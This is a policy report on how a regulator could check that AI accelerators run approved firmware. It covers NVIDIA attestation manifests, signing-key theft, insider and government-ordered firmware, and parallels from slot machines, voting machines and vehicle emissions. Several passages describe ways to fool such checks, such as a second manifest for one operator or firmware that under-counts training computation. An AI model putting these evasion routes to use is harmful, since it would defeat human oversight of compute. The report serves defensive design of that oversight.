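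Investigation is more practical, especially if it starts with a reset and a second check, as NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises. If those steps cleared 90 of the 100 false alarms, the regulator would have 15 cases a day, five of them genuine. At two hours each, they would take 30 hours of staff time instead of 210.

The second check also gives a dishonest operator time to reload the approved firmware. The regulator should therefore keep the first report and look for accelerators that often fail the first check and then pass the second. If mismatches were random and occurred at this rate, the regulator would expect fewer than one accelerator in the whole fleet to fail three daily checks in a 30-day month. It should visit any accelerator that does, or at least request its repair records.

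Errors are often not random, and a single mistake can affect many machines at once. A report on Mozilla's bug tracker describes how IdenTrust, a company that issues website certificates, had a fault in copying data to a cloud service that made 326 certificates wrongly appear as revoked. Over 20 hours, the service gave 4,257 wrong answers and more than 76 million correct ones, an error rate of about one in 18,000. Even at that low rate, if the same fault hit the certificate for a popular driver's manifest, every GPU using that driver could fail on the same day.

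Changes to the checking service can cause similar trouble. In August 2025, NVIDIA changed how verifiers log in to its revocation service, and the new method did not work with older verifier software. If thousands of accelerators fail the check at the same time, the regulator should suspect its own list or the service before suspecting the operators. An automatic shutdown would take effect before the regulator could find the cause.

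### Custom and open-source drivers

One driver version can correspond to many different files. Operators can install a ready-made kernel module or build one on the server for its version of Linux, and the results will usually have different hashes. Some operators will also change the source code themselves, perhaps to fix a bug before NVIDIA does.

The GPU's report does not show these differences, as the forum user's modified driver demonstrated. A regulator that relied only on that report would accept harmless and harmful changes alike. If the regulator also checked the driver's hash through the CPU or TPM, it would detect both, but every custom build would then need approval. A minimum-version rule would not help, since anyone who edits the driver can also edit its version number.

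The regulator could limit this work by publishing hashes for a few standard builds and reviewing custom ones on request. For a small change, the operator could submit the source code and the exact changes, so that reviewers would not have to review the whole driver again. Operators with unusual systems would still wait longer for updates than those using a standard build.

### Would approval slow security fixes?

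Critics could reasonably object that an approval step leaves accelerators exposed to known flaws while fixes await approval. Companies that certify drivers for their own products already take some time to do so. Dassault Systèmes' *January 2026* (2026) announced on 10 February that the engineering software company had certified all its workstations with driver 582.16. The announcement came 13 days after NVIDIA's bulletin and 33 days after the driver's release. A regulator that examined the code as well as testing compatibility might take longer.

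Requiring approval could also favour large vendors. A start-up making its own accelerator would have to build an equivalent of NVIDIA's manifest service and pay for each review, and it would have far fewer chips to spread the cost over. Small cloud companies with custom software would be at a similar disadvantage to larger rivals with compliance departments.

Grace periods and minimum versions address much of the objection about delay. For example, a regulator could accept any signed security fix immediately, review it within 30 days, and keep the previous version valid for 14 days to give operators time to update. An operator could then have installed the April fix the day it appeared. But accelerators would run software the regulator had not yet examined, and a manufacturer could label almost any release a security fix. The regulator would have to be willing to withdraw a version after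 operators had installed it.

Minimum versions would also reduce the number of reviews. An exact list would have needed six approvals for the six Linux drivers from the first half of 2026, while a regulator that raised its minimums only after security bulletins would have acted twice. Small vendors would benefit too, but they would still have to build attestation into their chips and publish reference values. The reply is therefore only partly convincing for them, and a regulator might need to offer shared tools or a longer transition.

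## What does a signature on the reference values prove, and who gives it?

Under any approval rule, a regulator's verifier has to compare each report with reference values, and NVIDIA signs those values for its own GPUs. The signature shows who issued the values and that nobody has changed them since, but it can't show that the firmware is safe. NVIDIA also makes the chips, writes the firmware and sells both to the operators under inspection.

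### NVIDIA's overlapping roles

By default, NVIDIA performs every task in the table below. An operator or regulator could already take over some of them.

| Task | Could an operator or regulator do it today? |
|---|---|
| Make the chip and burn in its secret key | No |
| Certify that the key belongs to a genuine GPU | No, though a regulator can keep its own register of GPUs |
| Write and sign the firmware | No, because the GPU rejects firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed |
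| Produce and sign the reference values | No, though a regulator can choose which of them to accept |
| Host the manifests | Partly, by keeping copies |
| Compare reports with the manifests | Yes |
| Revoke certificates | Partly, by keeping a separate list of rejected versions |

Comparing reports with the reference values is the easiest task for a regulator to take over from NVIDIA, but the local verifiers that NVIDIA and Intel offer still get their manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA. A regulator that ran its own verifier would be protected if NVIDIA's service gave a wrong verdict, but not if a reference value were wrong, because both verifiers would use the same manifest.

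For its networking products, NVIDIA openly acts as both endorser and reference value provider, which it says helps others build their own verifiers. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* compares three arrangements for GPUs. It rates NVIDIA's cloud service highest for security and lowest for local control. The customer-managed option rates highest for control and lets its owner enforce custom policies, so it could apply a regulator's list of approved versions. But customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

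NVIDIA also controls who may use its services. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, access keys are optional for now, but every production deployment will eventually need one. NVIDIA's licence terms for these services restrict users without an enterprise licence to development work. A regulator would therefore want a law or contract guaranteeing its access, since it could not check new versions without new manifests.

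### Five things a signature could mean

People often take a signature to prove more than a file's origin. The table lists five separate statements that a signature on a manifest could support.

| Statement | Evidence needed | Do today's GPU manifests support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The file came from this signer | A valid signature and certificates | Yes |
| The hashes match this release | A measurement of the release | Yes, on NVIDIA's word |
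| The release came from this source code | A rebuild that produces the same file | No |
| Someone reviewed the source code | A reviewer's signed statement | No |
| A regulator permits its use | The regulator's signature or list | No |

NVIDIA generates the manifest during the same build as the driver or VBIOS, so it is in a good position to know that the hashes match the release. An outsider usually has to trust NVIDIA that they do. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the user who had loaded a modified driver also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply did not answer this.

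A regulator could still do a partial check on its own GPU by installing the public release, requesting an attestation report and comparing the hashes with the manifest. This would catch a manifest that listed the wrong hashes for that release, but it would not show what the release does. The regulator would also be trusting NVIDIA's hardware to measure NVIDIA's firmware correctly.

NVIDIA presumably reviews its code before releasing it, but a manifest contains no record of the review. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* accurately calls the contents of the manifests for its network products "reference claims" about a device's hardware and firmware. NVIDIA goes further in its general introduction to attestation, where it promises independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A matching hash can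 support "authentic" and "unmodified", but it doesn't show that the firmware operates as the regulator intends. The confirmation is also not very independent if NVIDIA supplies both the values and the verdict.

### Stolen keys

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA became aware of the intrusion on 23 February, according to a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022). The group leaked about 20 gigabytes of data, including two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows drivers and programs. Signing software with a certificate requires its private key, and the thieves evidently had the keys too, because researchers soon found malware with NVIDIA's signature.

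The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers.

The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US panel that examined major cyber incidents, found that some attackers in Lapsus$ and related groups used certificates stolen from one victim to sign malicious kernel drivers, then used the drivers to disable another victim's security software. An operator who wanted to disable a regulator's monitoring program would have a similar aim. Lapsus$ had only eight to ten known members, and the Board received no evidence that a state was behind it. A government trying to steal a signing key would have far more resources.

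None of these accounts mentions the keys that sign GPU firmware or manifests. If someone stole those, the effect would depend on which key it was:

- **Firmware key.** The GPU would run altered firmware but would also measure it. The hash would not match the manifest, so attestation would reveal the change.
- **Manifest key.** The GPU would still refuse altered firmware. However, the thief could sign a new manifest for an old, flawed version that NVIDIA had withdrawn. A GPU running that version would pass if the verifier accepted the manifest.
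- **Both keys.** Altered firmware would run and pass.
- **A key that certifies GPUs.** The thief could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine GPU and write whatever report it liked. Only a register of known GPUs would be likely to expose it.

Gu and colleagues found that GPU and manifest certificates form separate chains, so stealing a key from one chain need not compromise the other. A thief would also have to get a false manifest to the verifier. This would be hard if the verifier downloaded manifests directly from NVIDIA, and easier if it used a copy stored at the operator's site.

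Expiry dates offer limited protection here too. In a sample result published by Intel, the GPU's certificates expire at the end of the year 9999, so they effectively never expire, and NVIDIA would have to revoke a certificate if someone stole its key. The certificates for the driver and VBIOS manifests in the same sample expire in late 2027. If a regulator rejected expired certificates, sound machines with old drivers would start to fail the check then. If it accepted them, it would repeat the weakness in Windows. It could avoid both problems by checking each manifest before the certificate expires and keeping a dated copy.

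### A flawed signature check at AMD

If a device checks signatures badly, an attacker can load unapproved code without stealing the signing key. In February 2025, AMD disclosed such a flaw in how its processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Researchers at Google had found that someone with administrator rights on a server could load malicious microcode. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity, because an attacker could use it to break the protection of confidential virtual machines. The flaw affects five generations of processor design, Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*.

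This flaw would matter a great deal under an approved-software rule, because the operator already has the administrator rights that cloud customers worry an attacker might gain. A regulator that used an AMD processor to measure the GPU driver could have received a matching hash even though the operator had broken the machine's protection.

Attestation would not have revealed the problem before the researchers did, since a verifier had no reason to reject the affected versions. But with AMD's fix, a virtual machine can now confirm from the processor's attestation report that the server has the fix enabled. AMD gave computer makers the fix for most of its server processors in December 2024, about seven weeks before the announcement, and AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April 2025. Owners get the complete fix through BIOS updates from the maker of their computer, so a regulator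 would have to set a deadline for updating and reject older versions after it.

### Test keys in finished products

Manufacturers also make honest mistakes. Secure boot on a PC or server depends on a "platform key", which ultimately controls whose software the machine will start. The security company Binarly (2024) reported that hundreds of device models contained platform keys meant only for testing. Many of the keys' certificates had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes boot firmware for many computer makers, had generated the keys and had probably supplied them as examples, which the computer makers should have replaced before selling the devices.

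Binarly then let the public upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reported that 791 of about 10,095 uploaded images, or nearly 8 per cent, contained a test key. People chose what to upload, so this figure is not an estimate for all computers. The affected products included enterprise servers, medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. The most common key, found in 230 images, had already leaked on GitHub. A test key that another firmware company, Insyde, generated in 2011 was still in products from 2024.

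These machines could easily have passed attestation. Measured boot can record a machine's secure-boot keys, but if the manufacturer had shipped the test key, the manufacturer's reference values would include that key and the hashes would match. Binarly found the problem by examining the firmware itself.

Some mistakes by a signer are much easier to notice than others. If NVIDIA published the wrong hash for a popular driver, sound GPUs would fail verification and customers would complain within hours, but a manifest that correctly describes a bad release causes no verification failures.

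A signer may also decline to fix its mistake. Intel responded in *PKFail* (2024) that its products on Binarly's list had reached the end of their life and would receive no updates. A regulator would face the same problem with accelerators that stayed in use after the manufacturer stopped supporting them.

### The CENSUS study of H100 machines

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens-based security company CENSUS, gives a practical example of how much outsiders can check for themselves. To find out whether attestation could cover the CPU and GPU together, CENSUS used Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs, then in private preview. It verified the CPU's reports first by itself, using Intel's published certificates, and then through Intel's verification service. For the GPU, it used NVIDIA's remote service.

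Intel's combined check of the CPU and GPU did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two reports itself. A program in the virtual machine created a new certificate and put its hash in the CPU's signed report. The customer's computer then requested the GPU's result over a connection secured with that certificate. This confirmed that the report and the result came from the same virtual machine.

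CENSUS built its own machine image, calculated one of the main boot measurements in advance, and found the same value in the signed report. It also rebuilt the program that signs the CPU's reports from Intel's source code, and the hash matched that of Intel's official version. Today's GPU manifests lack this kind of evidence, which ties a released file to source code that anyone can read.

CENSUS could not do the same for two other parts of the system:

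- **Boot firmware.** Google published a signed file for checking the virtual machine's first program but not its source code. CENSUS concluded that customers must either accept the firmware blindly or do a lot of reverse engineering.
- **The TDX module.** This is the Intel software that isolates confidential virtual machines from the host. Intel offered no way for outsiders to rebuild it, so they could compare its hash with a value they had been given but could not derive that value. The field meant to identify the module's signer was empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel itself was the signer.

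CENSUS also found that the design concentrates trust in Intel. Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's reports, so it could re-sign an altered report and the certificates would still be valid. CENSUS calls this unlikely, and nothing in the study suggests that Intel has done it.

Intel's verification service is another party to trust. It returns a signed verdict, and a customer who doesn't compare that verdict with the original report is relying on the service instead of the hardware. During its tests, CENSUS found and reported to Intel a bug that showed this reliance could fail without any malice. This is another reason for a regulator to keep the original reports, so that it can recheck a sample.

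The study covered preview machines on a single cloud in early 2025, and Intel or Google may have opened up more of their software since. Its findings about source code probably understate the difficulty for accelerators, because CENSUS could rebuild one part of Intel's software from code Intel had published, but most of the H100's firmware is closed.

### Insiders and government orders

An employee with access to NVIDIA's build and signing systems could add a hidden function to the firmware before the company signed it. The manifest would then list the hash of the altered version, and every GPU running it would pass attestation. Attestation could not detect the change, because all the signatures would be genuine.

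Attackers try to recruit insiders. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some groups paid employees and contractors to hand over passwords or carry out actions inside their company's systems. Lapsus$ offered insiders at telecoms companies up to $20,000 a week to help it take over phone numbers. Access to a system that signs firmware for AI chips could be worth far more to a government or a large AI developer.

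A government could get the same result by ordering the manufacturer to sign special firmware, perhaps in secret. There seems to be no public example involving AI accelerators, but the possibility would matter under a treaty. If American firmware had to monitor Chinese data centres, China would want assurance that the firmware did nothing else, and NVIDIA's signature could not provide that. NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of each GPU's private key, but destroying them would not help much, because NVIDIA could still certify a new key as belonging to a GPU and use it to produce false reports, much as Intel could.

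The order might be fake. The Board studied criminals who had impersonated police officers to get customer data from companies. Researchers were tracking at least 112 internet domains used for these fake requests, some of which belonged to real law enforcement agencies. A manufacturer would need a reliable way to confirm who was asking before it signed anything at a government's request.

The manufacturer could also deceive the regulator on its own initiative, as companies have done with approved software in other industries.

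### Different manifests for different parties

A signer could also issue two manifests for the same version. Suppose NVIDIA, willingly or under orders, made a special build for one operator and gave it an ordinary version number. The operator's GPUs would fail a check against the normal manifest, but they would pass if NVIDIA's server gave the regulator a special manifest when the regulator inspected that operator. Both manifests would have valid signatures, and the regulator would see nothing unusual.

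There is no evidence that NVIDIA does this, though its server could probably tell requesters apart by IP address, and more reliably once access keys are mandatory.

Comparing copies could expose the second manifest, though attestation alone would not. The IETF's wiki shows a response from NVIDIA's server that contains the manifest, a SHA-256 hash and the date of the last update. Regulators in two countries could compare the hashes they received for the same version. If the hashes differed but the dates matched, they would have good reason to ask why. This works only if someone who is not part of the deception receives the other manifest, which is why some engineers favour a public log of everything a signer issues.

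### What changes if the regulator signs too?

A regulator could sign a list of the manifests it accepts, identifying each by its hash. The regulator's verifier would then reject any manifest not on the list, even if NVIDIA's signature was valid. Neither the GPU nor NVIDIA's manifests would have to change. However, the GPU itself would not enforce the list, unlike in Kelly's two-signature design.

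The second signature adds a permission and makes some attacks harder. If someone stole NVIDIA's manifest key and signed a new manifest for a withdrawn version, that manifest would not be on the regulator's list. A special manifest for one operator would fail for the same reason. The regulator would get these benefits without reading any code, as long as it started with the right manifest.

A regulator that signed without inspecting the firmware would learn nothing about it. If an insider altered a release, it would reach the regulator through the normal channel with a valid signature, and the regulator would approve it along with the others. Red Hat, which distributes Linux, is in a similar position when it passes on closed files from hardware makers. In *CVE-2024-56161*, its notice about the AMD flaw, Red Hat admits that it has little or no visibility into such files and in most cases "merely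 acts as a release vehicle". With a regulator's signature, however, the public might assume that the regulator had examined the firmware.

The regulator could learn more by doing more of the checking itself. Testing each release on its own GPU would confirm that the hashes belong to that release. Rebuilding the firmware from source would show that the released file came from the code NVIDIA supplied, and would catch an insider who altered the file during the build. Only a review of the code could find a hidden function in the source, and even a careful review might miss one. For the rebuild and the review, NVIDIA would have to hand over its source code and build tools, presumably under a confidentiality agreement. The regulator should publish which of these checks it has done for each version, so that nobody assumes a permitted version has also been reviewed.

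A regulator can fail in the same ways as a manufacturer. Someone could steal its key or bribe its staff, or its government could order it to approve something. Requiring signatures from both limits the damage, because an attacker would need to compromise two organisations. But either organisation can then delay a security fix.

### The case for leaving it to the vendor

It makes sense for NVIDIA to sign the reference values because it knows what each release contains. For closed firmware, anyone else would have to copy the values from NVIDIA or read them off a GPU. NVIDIA can also publish a manifest with a new driver, without the delay a separate signer would add.

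NVIDIA also argues that hosting the manifests outside the customer's systems keeps them safe if those systems are compromised. A regulator has an even stronger reason to get the reference values from NVIDIA rather than from the operator under inspection, because the operator may want to change them.

NVIDIA has reason to protect its reputation, because cloud companies and AI developers trust its GPUs with valuable models and might buy elsewhere if it signed malicious firmware. The AMD case also suggests that a large vendor can fix a serious flaw responsibly, since fixes for most server processors went out before the announcement.

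However, a hidden function would hurt a company's reputation only if people found it, and outsiders would struggle to find one in closed firmware. Concern for reputation also protects best against faults that harm customers. A customer might not mind, and might even prefer, firmware that under-reported its GPU use to a regulator. NVIDIA would have little commercial reason to look hard for such a fault, and its largest customers would be the operators that the regulator most wanted to check.

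A regulator could reasonably rely on NVIDIA to confirm where a manifest came from and, with occasional tests on the regulator's own GPUs, to report the hashes correctly. It has much less reason to rely on NVIDIA's signature for firmware that counts or limits computation, because a false figure could benefit both NVIDIA and its customer. If the regulator can inspect only part of the code, it should inspect that firmware first.

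## How have regulators checked approved software on other machines?

Gambling regulators, election officials, vehicle inspectors and weights-and-measures authorities all check that machines run approved software. Most of these checks are simpler than attestation, but the arrangements resemble what a regulator of AI accelerators would need.

| Machine | Who approves the software | Who supplies the reference value | How an inspector checks | How often |
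|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | The gambling regulator, usually after laboratory tests | The laboratory or the regulator | Reads the memory chip with a separate device | On inspection, or when someone questions a machine |
| US voting machine | A federal commission, then often the state | An accredited laboratory | Copies the files and hashes them on another computer | On delivery; in Texas, now also for each election |
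| Car in California | The state's air regulator | The manufacturer | Reads a number that the car calculates | Usually every two years |
| Car under UN Regulation 156 | A national approval authority | The manufacturer | Reads an identification number | No fixed interval in the regulation |
| Measuring instrument in Europe | An independent body that a government has designated | The manufacturer, with the value recorded at approval | Reads the software's identifier and examines the seals | At intervals set by national law |

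### Slot machines

A slot machine's control program decides when the player wins. In the simplest design, the program is stored on a read-only memory chip, which the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standard 1* defines as one that nobody can alter while it is installed. Changing the program requires opening the cabinet and swapping the chip, so an inspector only has to check the chip.

Under *GLI Standard #11* (2000), approval starts when a supplier submits its equipment to Gaming Laboratories International, the private testing company behind the standard, which issues a certificate if the equipment complies. On chips that ultraviolet light can erase, the standard requires the label to cover the chip's small window so that nobody erases or alters the program by accident.

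Some regulators also check what the program does. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, issued by Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, requires an independent review of the source code of every new control program. The reviewer must trace the code from the random-number generator to the result of the game.

Casino inspectors can check a slot machine with a handheld reader. Kobetron's *GI-4000Pro User Manual* (2024) describes one that verifies the data in the machine's memory and identifies a component's status in a given jurisdiction. Because the inspector's own device reads the chip, the slot machine's software cannot falsify the result. Accelerator regulators have no equivalent, because a GPU has to take the measurement itself.

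According to the Illinois Gaming Board's *Analysis of Questioned Electronic Gaming Devices*, when an agent questions a slot machine, it is examined in front of the agent and a representative of the casino's owner. If they cannot clear the fault, the next step is to verify the chip's signature, which in this industry means a fingerprint of its contents.

Many newer machines store their programs on rewritable media, which makes them more like accelerators. *Control program requirements*, in the South Dakota Administrative Rules, requires such a machine to authenticate all its critical game files itself. Every control program must also test its memory at least once per game, using a method that detects 99.99 per cent of possible failures. This test protects against failing chips more than against cheating, because someone who replaced the program could also remove the test.

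### Ronald Harris and the inspectors' laptops

In the early 1990s, the corruption in Nevada's system was in the inspection itself. Ronald Harris was one of only five people who reviewed electronic games for the state's Gaming Control Board, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*.

Agents in the field used laptops to check that slot machines were working correctly. Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. When an agent connected a laptop to inspect a machine, the program installed a cheat that produced a jackpot after a particular sequence of coins. Prosecutors used tax forms to trace at least $42,000 in jackpots but said nobody knew the full amount.

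Harris also found a way to cheat without touching the machines. Manufacturers had to give regulators their confidential source code, which even the casinos could not see. He used some of this code to predict the numbers in keno, a lottery-like game. A signature check could not have caught this, because the game was running exactly the approved program.

The keno scheme ended in January 1995, when an accomplice won $100,000 in Atlantic City. Casino staff became suspicious because he wanted cash and had no identification. In Nevada, the Las Vegas Sun's *Ex-Control Board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* (1999) credits the manager of the Board's own laboratory with uncovering the slot-machine cheating. The state attorney general's office confirmed in a letter, which the newspaper published as *Public comment inappropriate*, that Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating. A judge sentenced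 him to seven years in prison, and the Board changed its internal controls.

An accelerator regulator would need to protect the same two things from its own staff: the verifier and any firmware source code it obtains from manufacturers. The people who check the verifier should not be the people who build it. An employee who leaked the source code could help an operator find a flaw in an approved version and exploit it without changing any hashes.

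### How a US laboratory makes a "trusted build"

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems. EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual* (2026) describes this certification programme as voluntary. A state may use it, add its own examination (as Texas does), or do neither.

The EAC doesn't take the manufacturer's word for which program came from which source code. An accredited laboratory compiles the program itself, in what EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual* calls a trusted build:

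1. The laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source code and records a hash of every module.
2. It completely erases a computer, installs the tools needed for the build and hashes the result. The manufacturer may watch.
3. It checks that the source code and the tools are unchanged, compiles the program, and hashes the program and the installation disks.
4. It installs the program on the voting system under test and hashes every voting-system file on each device.
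5. It deposits the source code, build instructions, program and hashes with the EAC, along with the storage drive from the computer that made the build.

According to the EAC's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?*, the laboratory also obtains commercial software, such as the operating system, from outside suppliers and checks that it is unmodified. This prevents a manufacturer from adding an altered copy of Windows to the build.

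This gives election officials much better reference values than accelerator customers have. The hashes come from a laboratory that has read and compiled the source code. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory, but needs the EAC's written consent to switch to another.

The manufacturer also supplies the tools that officials use to compare a machine's software with the certified version. In 2020, Texas examiners found serious faults in one company's tools and procedures.

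### A match with nothing to compare

Election Systems & Software is the largest US maker of voting machines. To check one of its ballot scanners, an official copies the scanner's software to one USB stick and puts the trusted hashes and the company's checking scripts on another. The official then runs the scripts on a separate computer.

After an examination in August 2020, Brian Mechler, an engineer who examines voting systems for Texas, ran a script meant to compare a voting machine's firmware with a file of trusted hashes, but he forgot to include the file. *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (Mechler, 2020) shows that the computer displayed an error message saying that the file did not exist, and then "DS200 firmware matches Trusted Hash File," although the script had compared nothing. Mechler found the same bug in the scripts for five other models.

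The cause was a small programming mistake. The script ran diff, a standard program that lists the differences between two files, and treated an empty list as a match. With one file missing, diff had no differences to list. The script did not check the code that diff returns when it finishes, which is 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong.

The federal process had not caught the bug. In *Voting's Hash Problem*, Zetter, a journalist who covers election security, found no indication that laboratories tested whether such tools worked. The US Government Accountability Office urged the EAC in 2008 to create a procedure for testing them, but noted four years later that the EAC had no plans to do so. Version 3.0 of the EAC's manual now requires laboratories to test the tools.

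An accelerator regulator could make the same mistake if its verifier treated a missing manifest as a pass. Before relying on any verifier, the regulator should test it with an altered report, an empty report and a report with no manifest, and confirm that it rejects all three.

### Reference values that officials made themselves

Voting systems also include office computers that prepare ballots and add up results. Under the ES&S procedure, officials were to make their own "golden" hashes of the software on these computers just after installation and compare later hashes with them. This could show whether the software had changed since installation, but not whether the installed version was the certified one. Letting accelerator operators register the hashes of their own machine images would have the same weakness.

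The hash check also worked poorly for detecting changes. When examiners tried it in January 2020, the output listed more than 6,000 changed files (Mechler, 2020, *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.0.0*). ES&S explained that the laptop had been through three other certification events since the golden hashes were created. The instructions required officials to confirm that every listed file was a log or data file. Mechler thought that after a few elections it would be nearly impossible to confirm this confidently.

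Texas also learned that ES&S employees had been doing the hash verification for some customers. Mechler called this "at best, a conflict of interest", and the secretary of state's office told the company that one major purpose of the check was to keep the vendor honest. When Zetter asked about the practice, ES&S denied it and said its technicians confirmed that they had installed the right version, then encouraged customers to run the hash check themselves. But Zetter also reports that one Texas county's contract would have voided its warranties if anyone other than ES&S did the acceptance testing, which in Texas includes a hash check.

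Mechler still recommended certifying the system, because it had counted accurately and he thought good procedures could make up for the faults. He advised counties to run the check themselves, with two people present. He also warned that he would not recommend future ES&S releases without substantial improvements.

### An old image file on 720 machines

In the same weeks, a hash check in Texas found that the software installed on the ExpressVote 1.0, a touchscreen device that prints a voter's choices, did not match the certified version. An ES&S representative said the mismatch was expected.

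The mismatch had a harmless cause, an outdated image file that displays a copyright date while the device starts. EAC's *ExpressVote 1.0 Trusted Build* (2020), a set of letters about the case, explains that technicians had updated the devices from a USB drive, a quick method that replaced the firmware but left the old image in place. The devices gave no warning, so only a manual comparison could reveal the mismatch.

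The way the file got there was more worrying, because no accredited laboratory had tested the USB method. The ES&S representative said the laboratory had approved it, but both laboratories involved denied this. Eighteen Texas counties had the affected configuration, and the state demanded a clean installation on all 720 of their devices. The EAC wrote to ES&S 35 days before the presidential election and threatened to begin decertification if the company did not cooperate. ES&S's list of places that might be affected included counties in Florida, Iowa, Idaho, Indiana and Kansas.

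Five days before the EAC's letter, a laboratory working for Texas had compared the source code and confirmed that the image was the only difference. The EAC treated the difference as a minor change to the certified system and on 14 October approved a change order, EAC's *ESS-1100* (2020), covering 19 versions. Zetter reports that the laboratories, the EAC and Texas agreed that counties could use the software.

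The hash check revealed that the vendor, ES&S, was installing certified software by an uncertified method, which no test of vote counting would have shown. But ES&S had been telling county officials to ignore the result. Christina Adkins, then legal director for elections in the secretary of state's office, objected that a county had no way to tell an expected mismatch from a malicious one and could only take the company's word. Mechler added that an insider would know exactly which file to tamper with.

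GPU operators have faced a similar problem with Google Cloud's known mismatch in record 9 and with failures caused by repaired memory. If a record often fails for a known harmless reason, a regulator should publish a second permitted value for that case rather than tell inspectors to ignore the record. This would be safer because any other value would still fail.

### How far Texas had got by 2024

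ES&S fixed most of these faults. Mechler (2022), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.2.0.0*, found that the scripts now warned users about missing files, and that officials checked the office computers against hashes from the laboratory. However, this check ran on the computer being inspected, and Mechler wanted a separate machine to do it, as with the scanners.

Two years later, the examiners reviewed the procedure again. Hurley (2024) argues in *ECO 1167 related to ES&S Voting System "ESS 6.3.0.0"*, a letter published with the other examiners' reports, that hash validation deserves more emphasis in certification. In one of those reports, the examiner found trusted hashes on the vendor's own CD and said the vendor should not supply them. The examiner also pointed out that the checking script was plain text, so someone could edit it to report no discrepancies,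 and wanted counties to get both the script and the hashes from the EAC or the state.

The procedure now lists five files that officials should expect to differ: an installation log, which contains the installation date, and four database configuration files. This is much better than a list of 6,000, although a hash check no longer protects those five.

### Emissions software in California

California's Smog Check is closer to attestation, because the inspector relies on a number that the car calculates. The engine computer runs a checksum over its emissions software and settings. It provides the result, called a calibration verification number, and the software's identifier through the car's diagnostic port. Manufacturers give the state the valid combinations of identifier and number.

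Since July 2021, a car has failed the Smog Check if its software is neither the manufacturer's nor a modification the state has approved. The rule is aimed mainly at owners who install "tuning" software that increases power but makes the exhaust dirtier. The Smog Check is unusual among these checks because the suspect is the owner, who has the car at home for two years between inspections.

The number is much weaker evidence than a GPU's report, because the car doesn't sign it with a secret key and the inspector sends no nonce. Tuning software could in principle store the number the original software would have produced and give that to the inspector. The check works against people who install a modification without thinking about the inspection, but probably less well against a supplier who designs one to pass.

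### Software identification numbers under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates to vehicles, including over-the-air updates. It provides for an identification number, called an RXSWIN, for the software relevant to a particular UN safety or environmental regulation. A car might have one number for its steering software and another for its brake software, and one number can cover software on several of the car's computers.

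The manufacturer assigns the numbers and keeps a register of the software versions each one refers to, with data for checking their integrity. The approval authority can audit this register. The manufacturer needs an extension of the approval and a new number for an update that changes something the authority approved, but not for an update to the music player.

An identification number is only a label, so reading it proves less than comparing a hash. But the number gives the authority a stable name for a whole set of software. An accelerator regulator could likewise approve a combination of driver, VBIOS and monitoring program under a single number, as long as its verifier still checked the software's hashes.

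### Volkswagen's defeat device

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of putting illegal software in about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States. The software recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It switched the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

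Comparing hashes could not have revealed that Volkswagen's software cheated on emissions tests. The software was Volkswagen's own, so an unmodified car would have produced the same hash that the company had given the authorities. Regulators had wrongly approved the software because they relied on a test that it could recognise.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the high emissions without needing to see the software. In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, they fitted measuring equipment to cars and drove them on ordinary roads. California's regulator and the EPA then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. During that time, Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update, but further tests showed that emissions were still too high.

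Firmware that counts an accelerator's computation could cheat in the same way. If the regulator always tested it with the same short job, the firmware could detect that job and count correctly, then count only half the computation in a real training run. A better test would use ordinary training software, vary the jobs, and compare the count with something the firmware does not control, such as the electricity supplied to the server.

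### Separating the software that needs approval

European rules for measuring instruments contain the most useful idea for reducing a regulator's work. The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive covers devices such as electricity meters, fuel pumps and taximeters. Guide 7.2 from WELMEC, the organisation in which European measurement authorities cooperate, explains how to meet the directive's software requirements. The guide is not binding, but manufacturers and the bodies that approve instruments use it widely.

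The guide distinguishes "legally relevant" software from other software. In a fuel pump, the legally relevant software includes the code that calculates the volume and price, displays them and protects them from alteration, but not the code that shows advertisements. If the manufacturer keeps the two properly separate, it can change the advertisements without a new approval.

Proper separation requires the legally relevant software to have its own identifier, which an inspector can read. Other software may communicate with it only through a defined interface, and no command sent through that interface may improperly influence the measurement. The customer must also be able to tell the official reading from anything else on the screen.

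Under the guide, the instrument verifies that an update to the legally relevant part of its software is authentic and intact before using it, and records the update in a log that inspectors can read later. A similar log on an accelerator would help detect an operator who switches to unapproved firmware between checks, provided the operator could not erase the log.

If the regulator had to approve only an accelerator's start-up code, the code that signs its attestation reports and a computation counter, it could ignore most driver releases. Of the six Linux drivers that NVIDIA released in the first half of 2026, it would have to review only those that changed one of these three components or the interface to them.

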